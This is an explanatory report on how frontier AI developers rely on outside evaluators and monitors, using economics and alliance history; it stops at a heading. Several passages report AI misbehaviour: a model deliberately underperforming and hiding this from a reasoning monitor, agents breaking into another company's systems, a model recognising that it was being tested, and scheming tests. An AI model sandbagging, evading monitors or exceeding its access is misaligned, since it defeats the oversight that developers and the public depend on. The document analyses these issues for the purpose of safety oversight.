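# Relying on outside providers for safety functions such as evaluation, monitoring and defence

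## What it means to rely on an outside provider for safety

An organisation relies on an outside provider for safety when it leaves someone else to do a task whose failure would allow serious harm. A small country may count on an ally's army instead of raising its own large one. A factory owner may depend on a hired inspector to measure the chimney's emissions. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also choose whether to rely on others for safety each time they prepare a release.

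Suppose an AI developer has to find out, before release, whether its new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. It can run the test itself, with staff who know the model well but work for the company that wants to sell it. It can hire a specialist firm, whose staff know the field but want the developer to hire them again. Or it can give access to an independent body, such as a government institute, that chooses its own tests and is accountable to someone other than the developer.

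In practice developers mix these. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI asked the model 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Astra got 55.78% right, against a threshold of 31% that OpenAI had derived from the scores of expert virologists, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The questions came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, which also ran its own evaluation on pre-release versions of the model. For cyberattacks, OpenAI did its own testing and brought in a security firm, Irregular. Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, though it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether Astra had abilities that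 would help it escape monitoring. It found some, but had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model carries out tasks with tools.

In this report, the client is the organisation that depends on someone else for a safety function, and the provider is the outside body that performs it, whether a firm, a nonprofit, a government institute or an ally. A client relies on a provider when it acts on the provider's work and could not replace that work at once. A developer that reads an outsider's report but bases its decisions on its own results does not rely on the outsider. Neither does a developer that acts on the report but could have its own staff repeat the test within days.

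A developer can also depend on outsiders for tests it runs itself. OpenAI added three tests for Astra to probe the highest level of biological risk in its framework. It runs them in-house, but they are based on unpublished laboratory data from outside scientists. Tests become less useful as models improve, and OpenAI suspects that two of its older biology tests already have. A developer that cannot produce new data will have to go back to someone who can.

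### Evaluation, monitoring and defence

Safety functions differ in when the work happens, what the provider has to see and what it has the power to do.

| Function | Timing | Data needed | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: judging what a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold | At a given moment, often before release | The model, sometimes a version without safeguards, plus documents and earlier results | Report and recommend |
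| Monitoring: watching a system in use | Continuous | Live activity, and the model's written reasoning where there is any | Raise an alarm |
| Defence: stopping or repelling a harm | As the harm begins or unfolds | Live activity and a way into the systems involved | Halt, block or repel |

OpenAI's internal arrangements for Astra illustrate the difference between monitoring and defence. Whenever the model uses tools, a monitoring system looks for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and pages people who can defend against it by stopping the work. OpenAI could in principle outsource the monitoring and keep the defence in-house. The usefulness of an alert would then depend on how quickly the people paged could act and how much authority they had.

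### Adding, checking and replacing

People in the industry use "third-party assessment" for arrangements that have little in common. Sometimes the outsider adds to work that the client already does. OpenAI, for example, wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that government institutes and independent groups "add an additional layer of validation for key risks". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the company ran most evaluations of the model in-house, and it thanks a number of outside testers for sharing their results. If the outsiders had withdrawn, both companies would have had less evidence but would still have had their own.

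An outsider can also check the client's work for the benefit of the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave the evaluator METR access to its most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose.

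Adding to a developer's safety work and checking it can look the same from outside, because similar people run similar tests on the same model. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask who reads the results and who can block their publication. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its narrow reviews, while METR can publish without permission, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will work inside OpenAI mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's work is therefore mostly adding, although OpenAI announced it alongside assessments that mainly produce public reports.

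It is really the public that relies on an outside checker. The developer has its own results, but outsiders cannot repeat the work, so when the checker cannot do its job, they have only the developer's account. This happened with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in the model's safeguards, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that everyone else had only OpenAI's word for it.

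Besides SecureBio and UK AISI, several other evaluators appear often in this field. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months as embedded evaluators (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour to improve public understanding of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's counterpart to UK AISI, and developers let both test models before release.

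Only the third relation is full reliance. In it, the outside provider replaces the client's own work. The client stops doing the test, or never learns how, and acts on what the provider tells it.

Developers say they do not intend to replace their internal safety work with outside assessments. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, states that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". The Forum reasons that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring independence, specialist knowledge and a fresh eye. Evaluators also describe their own role as limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's assessment "cannot supplant" other forms of public transparency and oversight. The Forum also notes that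 few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Part of the case against replacement is therefore that hardly anyone else could do the work, and that could change.

The Forum sorts outside assessments into three functions according to what the assessor does:

- **Confirmation.** The assessor stays within the developer's own framework. It may re-run selected tests, or ask whether a test measures the right thing (a quiz on pathogens may show general knowledge of microbiology and say little about the ability to make a weapon). It may also trace the argument from the results to the decision to release.
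- **Robustness.** The assessor brings methods of its own, which can include trying to break through the model's safeguards as an attacker would.
- **Supplementation.** The assessor builds tests for the developer's internal use, or lends capacity in a busy period, because the developer is short of specialists or staff.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that robustness work is worth adding as a model approaches one. It acknowledges that re-running a test properly requires a near-identical version of the model, which is often hard to arrange. It also notes that a review of methods cannot catch mistakes that appear only when the test runs, and that documents describe the safeguards a developer meant to build, which may differ from those in operation.

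This typology does not establish who depends on whom. Confirmation and robustness work can add to the developer's work or check it, depending on who receives the report. Both are meant for a developer that has done its own assessment, while supplementation can also serve one that has not. The Forum sees an advantage in developers being able to call on specialists without keeping large permanent teams for every possible risk. It also expects outsiders to be especially useful in classified areas, where a developer may lack the necessary data or expertise. In those areas, a developer may rely fully on a provider from the start, regardless of the general policy.

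Probably more often, a developer adds outside testing to its own and gradually lets it replace that work. For example, a developer might have five biologists on its safety team. In the first year they run a full set of tests, a biosecurity nonprofit runs its own, and the results agree. In the second year releases come faster, someone in finance asks why the company is paying twice for the same answer, and the biologists drop the tests that the nonprofit does best. By the third year two of the five have left, and the others spend most of their time arranging access for the nonprofit. The company's safety documents still describe the outside work as an extra layer. Then the nonprofit asks for six more weeks on a model that is due out in ten days, and nobody at the company can run the test. Nobody ever decided to rely on the nonprofit. The in-house tests looked wasteful because their results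 agreed with the nonprofit's, as everyone had hoped they would.

### Credible and reversible reliance

Full reliance need not be a mistake. Whether it is safe depends in large part on two properties.

A provider's promise is credible when the provider has both the means and the incentive to keep it under stress. Most evaluators could keep a promise to test any new model within two weeks if models arrived one at a time and the results pleased everyone. That promise is harder to keep when two developers move their releases up to the same two weeks, or when a developer might not invite the evaluator back after an unwelcome finding.

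An outside provider can have plenty of skill and goodwill and still lack the means to do the work. UK AISI's unfinished work on Astra is a small example. The release of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and retrain, is a starker one. OpenAI needed large-scale experiments to find out whether a malicious actor could retrain the model into something dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the necessary infrastructure and expertise are not commonly available outside major AI labs. OpenAI therefore asked the outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the experiments. Their comments led to changes in the final procedure, but even a sincere promise from them to take over the whole test would not have been credible.

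Reliance is reversible when the client can end it without leaving a dangerous gap in the safety function. A contractual right to cancel is not enough. The developer with three remaining biologists could dismiss its nonprofit tomorrow, but it would still need most of a year to rebuild the team. For a pre-release evaluation, it can delay the release until the team is ready, which is expensive but safe as long as it does wait. Monitoring leaves fewer options, because if the provider stops working while customers are using the system, the client must either switch the system off or let it run unmonitored.

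An arrangement can have one of these two properties without the other. A country protected by a strong and loyal ally may have a credible guarantee but be unable to go back to defending itself because it has dissolved its own army. A developer that has kept its own team can tolerate a rather unreliable provider. Each property therefore makes up to some extent for a lack of the other, and the worst position is to lack both without knowing it.

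### Why a safety function is unlike payroll

Companies outsource plenty of work without these concerns. If a payroll provider makes a mistake, somebody notices on payday and complains, and the client pays to correct it. After a few months, the client knows how good the provider is.

Safety failures are rare, so clients learn little about an evaluator from experience. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in twenty is dangerous. A lazy evaluator who passes every model without checking will get through ten models without an accident if all ten happen to be harmless, which has a probability of 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A perfect evaluator will pass ten models in a row with the same probability, because it does so only when all ten are harmless. Ten passes with no accidents therefore don't help the client tell the two apart. This assumes that every dangerous model that is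 passed causes an accident promptly and visibly. If the harm comes years later, or nobody traces it back to the model, the lazy evaluator's record will look better than it should.

Economists use the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Evaluation of AI models fits this description unusually well because the model being tested may be able to distort the result. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can hide deliberate underperformance but gives little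 evidence of how often a model would do so unprompted. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such underperformance reliably, and a client reading an outside evaluator's report is no better able to detect it.

Failures can also harm people outside the arrangement. When OpenAI's agents went out of control in the summer of 2026, they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A client and a provider who bargain only with each other will tend to agree on too little safety, because neither bears the whole loss from a failure. Third parties therefore have a stake in the terms of the bargain, and a client's satisfaction may not be good evidence that the provider is sound.

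What can a client write into a contract when it cannot observe the quality of what it buys? Will a provider perform in an emergency? Who should choose the provider, pay it, and decide what it may see and publish? How much of their evaluation and monitoring could AI developers hand over on these terms, and what happens if many of them rely on the same provider? What must each developer keep so that it can take the work back?

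## What a contract for a safety service can and cannot secure

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, and why most factory owners employ people when they could buy labour on the open market each morning. He answered that buying has its own costs, because someone has to find a supplier, agree on a price, write a contract and start again when circumstances change. Employing people saves some of these costs but adds the cost of managing staff. An AI developer that needs a biology test faces the same choice, which economists call "make or buy", when it decides whether to employ virologists or hire a firm.

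Oliver Williamson, who wrote a 1985 book on the subject, explained that buying is most likely to go wrong when one side has to make an investment that is worth little with any other partner. Suppose a developer agrees to pay a nonprofit $1 million to test a model. The nonprofit first spends $600,000 on software that works only with the developer's internal systems, and running the tests will cost another $200,000. Once the software is built, the developer can find a reason to reopen the deal and offer only $300,000. The nonprofit will probably accept, because that is $100,000 more than the remaining work costs, even though it loses $500,000 on the whole project. Economists call this hold-up. The nonprofit can also do it to the developer, by demanding more money when the release is ten days away and no other tester knows the systems.

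Much of the damage from hold-up happens before anyone reopens a deal, because a nonprofit that expects it will build a cheap general test where the developer needed a specialised one. The developer can reduce the risk by paying for the specialised software itself, or by choosing tests that work on many companies' models. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that general tests have limits, because drawing out a model's abilities can take repeated trial and error with that model.

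### Cutting what the contract leaves out

The client may get poor work even if nobody renegotiates the contract. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) built the standard model of this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government*, with prisons as their main example. A government can employ a warden to run a prison or hire a private contractor. Either way, the contract covers only the basics, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen in a prison. The manager can then look for ways to improve quality and ways to cut costs, such as hiring cheaper guards. Cutting costs usually harms quality. The government can see what the manager did but could not prove it in court, so the contract cannot reward or penalise it.

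The contractor decides matters that the contract leaves open, while the warden needs the government's permission. The contractor can therefore cut costs without asking and keep the savings, whereas the government will consider the harm to quality before it agrees to a cut the warden proposes. To be paid more for improving quality, the contractor has to negotiate, and under the model's assumptions the two sides split the gain equally. The warden gets at most half, and less if the government could carry out the same idea with a new warden.

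A numerical example shows how much this can matter. Let e be the effort that the manager puts into cutting costs. The effort costs e, saves 4√e and does hidden harm of 3√e, all in the same units of money. (Hart and colleagues assume that harm grows at least in proportion to effort; the square roots just keep the arithmetic simple.)

The contractor ignores the harm and chooses effort e to maximise 4√e − e. One more unit of effort saves 2/√e, so the contractor increases effort until 2/√e equals 1, at e = 4. The net gain to the two sides together is 4√e − 3√e − e, or √e − e, which is highest at e = 1/4. An employee whom the client could not replace gets half of the client's gain after harm, so the employee maximises ½√e − e and chooses e = 1/16.

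| Who chooses the effort | Effort | Saving | Hidden harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 4 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Irreplaceable employee | 0.06 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Efficient choice | 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The employee is too cautious and passes up some worthwhile savings. The contractor makes a profit of 4 and does harm of 6 without breaching the contract. If several firms compete for the work, the client may recover the profit of 4 through a lower price, but it still suffers the harm of 6.

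Contracting out is better when the hidden harm is small. If the harm were √e, the contractor would still choose e = 4, but the net gain would be 2, compared with 1.69 for the employee. With these savings, the two arrangements give the same net gain when the hidden harm is a third of the saving. This example leaves out improvements in quality, which the contractor often has the stronger incentive to make. In the full model, Hart and colleagues find that contracting out always lowers costs but may raise or lower quality. The case for doing the work in-house is strongest when the harm nearly cancels the savings and employees have decent incentives to improve quality.

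Hart and colleagues' model assumes that cost-cutting never does more harm than it saves at the margin, though they mention that leaving prison guards untrained might. But skipping a week of safety tests on a dangerous AI model could easily do far more harm than it saves in salaries. The contractor would still make the same choice, because it doesn't consider the harm, but the loss would be much larger.

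Another assumption in the model is that the client cares about the harm. In the basic version, the client is a government that represents the public, so it does. An AI developer has less reason to care, because most of the harm from a badly tested model would fall on people outside the company. Suppose the developer in the example does the work in-house but ignores the harm. The employee then maximises half the saving minus the effort, 2√e − e, and picks e = 1. The saving is 4, the harm is 3 and the effort is 1, so the net gain is zero. That is better than the contractor's result, but only because the employee keeps just half the saving and so has less reason to cut costs. Taking a safety function in-house is therefore a weaker remedy for a developer than for a government.

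### Buying a diagnosis

In the prison model, the government can at least see what the contractor did, but buyers of safety testing often cannot. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973, with repair services as a typical example. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes two senses in which economists have since used the term. In the first, the customer does not know what he needs but can tell afterwards whether the problem has been fixed, as with a car repair. In the second, the customer knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she received it, as with organic food. Safety testing combines the difficulties of both, because the client does not know how much testing a model needs, and a year without incidents after release does not show whether the testing was any good.

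Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways an expert can exploit a customer. Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem, overtreatment means doing more than necessary, and overcharging means billing for work the expert did not do. An evaluator might overcharge by billing for 200 hours of expert attacks on a model's safeguards when its staff spent 80. Undertreatment is the main danger for safety, because a shallow test can produce the same clean report as a thorough one.

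Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that market prices alone can keep experts honest under three conditions. Customers have to be alike. Having one expert do both the diagnosis and the repair has to be much cheaper than using two, so that customers stay for the repair after the diagnosis. And either customers can verify which repair was done, or the expert is liable for an insufficient one. The result does not carry over to safety testing, because an evaluator sells only diagnosis, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside the case in which customers cannot observe how much effort goes into the diagnosis.

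Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Asher Wolinsky studied that case in 2003, and *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) summarises their argument. If every expert diagnosed carefully, customers would have no reason to pay for second opinions, but without any second opinions, experts would have no reason to be careful. Any outcome with some careful work therefore also has some careless work and some double-checking. A developer that cancels its duplicate tests because the results always agree may be removing the incentive for care that made them agree.

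Liability seems the natural remedy, and it worked well in the laboratory. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had 936 participants trade in different versions of a market for expert services over sixteen rounds. Each customer had either a minor or a major problem, and only the seller found out which. With no protection, sellers gave 53% of the customers with a major problem the cheap treatment, which could not fix it, and the market achieved 18% of the possible gains from trade. When sellers were liable, it achieved 84%. When customers could only verify which treatment they had received, it achieved 16%, although theory had predicted that verification would work as well as liability.

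Liability in this experiment was unrealistically strong because the rules made it impossible for sellers to give an insufficient treatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer list the difficulties with real liability rules: a good treatment may fail by chance, the customer has to prove the failure, and a longer period of cover includes breakdowns the expert did not cause. Also, a nonprofit AI evaluator with a few million dollars could not pay for the harm from an epidemic, so liability for that harm would add little to the threat of bankruptcy.

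### Can reputation do the work instead?

Providers can reasonably reply that an evaluator that wants to stay in business for twenty years won't risk its reputation to save a few weeks of work. Many evaluators are also nonprofits, with no owners to keep the savings, and their staff often joined because they worry about AI.

The evidence for the first part of the reply is weak. In one version of the experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, so sellers could build a reputation. Without liability or verification, these sellers undertreated 56% of the customers who needed the expensive treatment, compared with 53% for anonymous sellers. Customers nevertheless bought more often, in 63% of cases instead of 45%. When customers could verify the treatment, undertreatment was 38% with recognisable sellers and 60% with anonymous ones,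 but the paper does not report this difference as statistically significant.

Reputation did reduce overcharging, from 88% to 62%. One plausible reason is that customers always saw the price they paid. Henry Schneider's field study of car repairs, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, had a similar result. An undercover customer told some mechanics he was new in town and looking for a regular garage, and told others he was about to leave. Mechanics who could hope for repeat business charged about 37% less for the diagnosis, but Schneider found no sign that they did better repairs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude from the wider literature that reputation has no systematic effect on fraud.

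The laboratory customers also learned immediately when a treatment had failed, whereas a client learns far less about whether a safety test worked. But those customers knew only their own history with a seller, while AI evaluators publish some of their work for anyone to criticise. Publication should help with mistakes that other experts can spot in a report, but not much with tests that the evaluator left out without saying so. Repeat business also gives an evaluator a reason to please the client, and a client under commercial pressure may want a pass.

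The point about motives has more support. In the version of the experiment with no protections, about a quarter of the sellers gave every customer an adequate treatment in all sixteen rounds, although they could have earned more by cheating. Clients would benefit from finding such providers, but the experiment does not show how, because its customers could not identify the honest sellers in advance.

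It does not test nonprofit status either, because its sellers kept what they earned. The earlier example suggests what that status might do. If a provider values each dollar it saves at 50 cents, it maximises 2√e − e and chooses e = 1, which raises the net gain from −2 to zero. If it values a saved dollar at 25 cents, it chooses e = 1/4, the efficient level. Nonprofit status could therefore help a good deal. But a nonprofit can use savings from one evaluation to fund another project it cares about more, or to pay the rent in a bad year, so how much it values savings depends on its finances as well as its charter.

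### What happens when the client measures more

If the client cannot count on reputation, it can try to write more requirements into the contract. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom identified a difficulty with this in 1991. When a job has several parts and pay depends on the ones the client can measure, the provider puts less effort into the rest. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator for each completed test, plus a bonus for delivering the report on time. The evaluator will run the standard question sets first, because they are quick and easy to count, and use any time left for the open-ended search for unforeseen behaviour. A flat fee can produce better work than a bonus because it does not draw effort away from the unmeasured parts.

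A client can still specify many of the inputs, and some make a large difference to the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which the model's performance rose by up to 59% when the evaluators let it process 100 million tokens (small units of text) instead of 10 million, and was still rising at the higher limit. An evaluator on a fixed fee could save money by using the smaller token budget, which would make the model look safer. A contract can require the evaluator to report the token budget, the exact system tested, the tools it had and the methods used to draw out its abilities, as the playbook recommends.

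Care in interpreting the results is much harder to specify. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. When people read the successful attempts, they found that some relied on shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A contract can require someone to read the attempts, but it is hard to write a clause that makes them read carefully. OpenAI also has an interest in which checks evaluators carry out, since the models are its own. Reading the attempts made GPT-5.4 look less capable, while the extra computing budget in the UK AISI test made the tested model look more capable. A client should ask for both kinds of check before it knows which way they will move the result.

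Local governments have decided for decades which services to contract out. *Contracting for Government Services* (Levin and Tadelis, 2007) examined how 1,043 US cities provided services from street repair to policing. For the study, 23 city managers rated thirty services by how hard it was to measure quality, how unpredictable the work was and how hard it would be to replace a contractor. Services that were one standard deviation harder to contract for on the combined measure were eight percentage points less likely to go to a private firm, a reduction of about 40%. More than 80% of cities that provided vehicle towing contracted it out to private firms. The managers rated policing as the hardest service to contract for, and city employees did it in nearly 90% of cities. Cities were also less likely to privatise services when residents were sensitive to their quality.

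This is evidence of what cities do, and they could be wrong. Levin and Tadelis also could not tell which of the three difficulties mattered most, because services that were bad on one were usually bad on all of them. Politics mattered too, as cities with an elected mayor contracted out somewhat less than those with an appointed manager. *Outsourcing Public Services*, a later review by Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson (2019), notes that researchers have struggled to find general factors that explain outsourcing. Its evidence on results is more directly useful. Outsourcing tends to turn out well in cost and quality for services that are easy to contract for. For difficult services, the findings are mixed, and most of the evidence favours public provision.

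Legal work was an exception. City managers considered it hard to contract for, but cities often hired outside lawyers anyway and usually paid them for their time. This fits the model Levin and Tadelis use, in which the best contract specifies either hours or results, never both. When results are hard to specify, a client without its own experts can still buy hours from good ones and direct what they do, but it then has to judge their work as it would an employee's. Another 12% of city services came through contracts with other public bodies, such as the county, and the smallest cities used this option most. A small AI developer might similarly turn to a government institute for a test it could not afford to build.

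### Planting cases with known answers

A client can also check a provider directly by mixing cases whose answers it already knows into the provider's ordinary work. Airports do this when they insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see. A developer could include transcripts that it knows contain dangerous answers among those an evaluator is grading, and count how many the evaluator catches.

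If the provider misses a fraction p of such cases, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the provider catches all 60 planted cases, the client can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. A provider that missed 5% of cases would have only a 4.6% chance of catching all 60.

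It takes about 300 cases without a miss to show that a provider's miss rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A single miss in 60 cases raises the upper bound on the rate to nearly 8%, and the client would then need 93 cases in total, with no further misses, to bring the bound back to 5%. Small tests are better for exposing a bad provider than for certifying a good one. Ten correct answers out of ten are consistent with a miss rate as high as about 26%, but a provider that misses one case in five has an 89% chance of missing at least one case in ten.

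These figures hold only if the provider treats the planted cases like any others. If its staff can recognise 40 of the 60 and take special care over them, only the other 20 show how the provider handles ordinary cases, and the bound is about 15%. A provider that uses an AI model for some of its checking has the same problem, because the model might notice which transcripts look artificial. OpenAI reports that in one Apollo Research test of GPT-5.5, 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

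The more serious limit is that the bound covers only failures like the ones the client planted. An evaluator may catch sixty requests for help with known viruses and still overlook a model that puts subtle mistakes into medical advice. The planted failures also need to vary, because sixty versions of the same request reveal little more than one would. A client cannot plant the most worrying failures, which are the ones nobody has imagined.

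Clients should also plant harmless cases, because a provider that always raises the alarm would catch every harmful one. Whoever writes the cases has to want an honest answer. When an outside provider checks a developer on behalf of the public, the developer should not test that provider. A government institute or a rival evaluator would be a better choice. A back-check, in which a second inspector repeats a sample of the first one's work, serves a similar purpose without invented cases.

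To test a full pre-release evaluation, the client would naturally plant an entire model with a known flaw, but no client will train sixty of them. It can instead plant many small cases inside the work, such as answers to grade or logs to read, and perhaps one or two flawed models. The client will then know a fair amount about the evaluator's attention to detail but much less about its overall judgement.

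### Two services compared

How much these remedies achieve depends on the service. Thurnherr and colleagues propose criteria for deciding which AI evaluations government institutes, their contractors, independent groups and AI companies should each develop. They first ask who is capable, considering expertise, money, security clearance and access to the model. Then they ask which of these candidates would be fastest and which is independent enough for the risk in question. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, they ask whether a public body would notice if the evaluation did not work, and how long that would take.

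Thurnherr and colleagues give the example of a study of biological uplift, meaning how much a model helps people with a dangerous biological task. Researchers might recruit 200 novices, give half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and have experts grade the novices' laboratory plans. Such a study needs biologists but no unusual access if it uses no classified information and the developer is not releasing the model for download. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies fund several outside groups to develop such studies, and perhaps also require companies to develop some that others can verify. For tests that involve detailed weapons instructions, classified data and deep access to the model, they prefer government institutes. Their proposals came out of a workshop, and they do not report a trial. Some of them work for evaluators that might receive the funding,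 but their reasoning about access and secrecy seems sound.

An uplift study suits a contract fairly well, because the client can specify much of what makes it informative. Suppose 20% of novices succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it. By the usual statistical standard, a study with 100 people in each group will detect that difference almost nine times in ten. A study with 20 in each group will detect it fewer than three times in ten, and otherwise the researchers will report no significant uplift. A client that understands this can specify the number of participants in the contract, along with the time allowed and the exact version of the model. The risk of hold-up is also modest, because the researchers can reuse most of the design for the next model or another company.

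The contract won't ensure that the researchers teach the novices to use the model well, or that the graders read closely. The client can test the graders by slipping in sixty plans with fatal errors and sixty sound ones. It can also ask for a third group of novices who get help from a human expert. If they do no better than the novices with only the internet, the study was probably too insensitive to detect help from the model either.

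A review of training practices is much harder to buy. Reviewers try to find out whether a company's training could have taught its model something dangerous, for example by rewarding it for hiding its reasoning. They have to read internal records and interview staff, and what they learn about one company's systems is of limited use at another. By the criteria of Thurnherr and colleagues, the company's own researchers are the most capable candidates, but they are also the least independent. If outside reviewers overlook something, a public body may not notice for years. The contract can guarantee reviewers a number of days and access to listed documents, but the important document may be one that nobody knew to list. Paying reviewers for each problem they find would lead them to report many small ones.

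Planting flaws does not help much here either. A company might manage to hide three realistic flaws in its training records, but even if the reviewers found all three, their miss rate could still be as high as 63%. It makes more sense to hire reviewers for their time and judgement, as cities hire lawyers, and to have two teams review the same records without talking to each other. Suppose one team finds eight problems and the other finds six, with four in common. The second team found half of the first team's eight, so its six are probably about half of all the problems, which suggests a total of twelve. The teams have found ten between them, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate is likely to be too low, because a problem that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other too.

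## Whether the provider will perform when it is needed: evidence from military alliances

Planted cases and second teams show a client how well a provider does routine work. They reveal much less about whether it will keep a promise that it may have to honour only once in twenty years, during an emergency. Countries have long relied on such promises. Between 1816 and 2003, they formed 265 defence alliances (treaties that promise military help against an attack), according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Researchers know which allies helped when war broke out, so alliances provide the longest record of what happens when someone leaves defence to others.

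### A promise that is costly to keep

Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted they would defend France. The United States would defend its own territory whatever it had promised, but defending France might mean fighting a nuclear war over another country's territory. An ally can make such a promise sincerely and still change its mind when it sees what keeping it would involve.

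For example, suppose that helping would do the ally 100 units of harm and that saving its partner would bring it 70 units of benefit. The ally would be 30 units worse off helping than staying out, so it stays out, and an attacker can predict this.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a promise more convincing. They can sink costs, which means spending money in advance, for instance to mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer if they back out, for instance because voters would punish them. With the numbers above, a penalty of 40 for backing out is enough, since the ally now loses 30 by helping and 40 by staying out. Spending 40 in advance is not enough, because the money is gone either way and the ally still prefers to stay out. The spending can only show that the ally cares more about its partner than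 people thought, and only if an ally that planned to stay out would not have spent 40 on a bluff.

Real advance spending often does more than this, because it can also lower the cost of helping. If troops already stationed in the partner's country cut that cost from 100 to 60, the ally gains 10 by helping.

Schelling thought that American commitments depended on giving up options the government might find too attractive in an emergency. He compared this to an army burning the bridge behind it so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat. In Fearon's model, leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, so that backing down later would hurt them, than by sinking costs up front, although tying their hands brings a greater risk of war.

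Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states hardly ever commit themselves to fight with no way out. Fighting the wrong war would do so much harm that leaders want to keep their options open, and they would rather spend money in advance. He finds flexible wording in every alliance treaty since 1945. He also argues that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send troops to Europe as tripwires, small contingents whose deaths would force the United States to fight. If he is right, a client should expect a provider to offer spending and goodwill more readily than a promise it can't get out of.

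### Abandonment and entrapment

In 1984, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that allies have about each other. They fear abandonment, when an ally fails to help, and entrapment, when an ally drags its partner into a fight the partner does not want. Measures against one tend to make the other worse. For example, a firm, unconditional promise reassures the country that may need help, but it also lets that country take more risks that could draw its ally into a fight.

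Taiwan's leader Chiang Kai-shek used this in the 1950s. By August 1958 he had moved about a third of his forces to Quemoy and Matsu, small islands just off the coast of mainland China. Evacuating Quemoy under fire would have been very difficult, so the troops there would have had to fight, and Schelling thought the United States would probably have had to help them.

Countries try to use treaty terms to manage two fears: that an ally won't help them, and that an ally will draw them into a war. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* examines how they adjust the precision of their promises and how closely they integrate their forces. Most American bilateral treaties are vague. They commit each side to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", without specifying how, when or on what scale. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley found that alliances have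 drawn the United States into far fewer conflicts than many observers assume. Entrapment may be rare, or vague wording may prevent it. If the wording prevents it, the vagueness that protects the United States also leaves its allies without the firm promise they hoped for.

A country that abandons an ally may also face a smaller penalty than its partners hope. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that the United States would not necessarily lose the trust of its other allies if it deserted one, because allies who fear a wider war more than they fear being deserted may welcome the decision. Shared values may not make allies much more reliable either. Nieman and Gibler, writing for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, report that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to renege, not on whether the allies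 are democracies. By analogy, a nonprofit provider's mission is less reassuring when keeping a promise is expensive and backing out is easy.

### How often allies keep their promises

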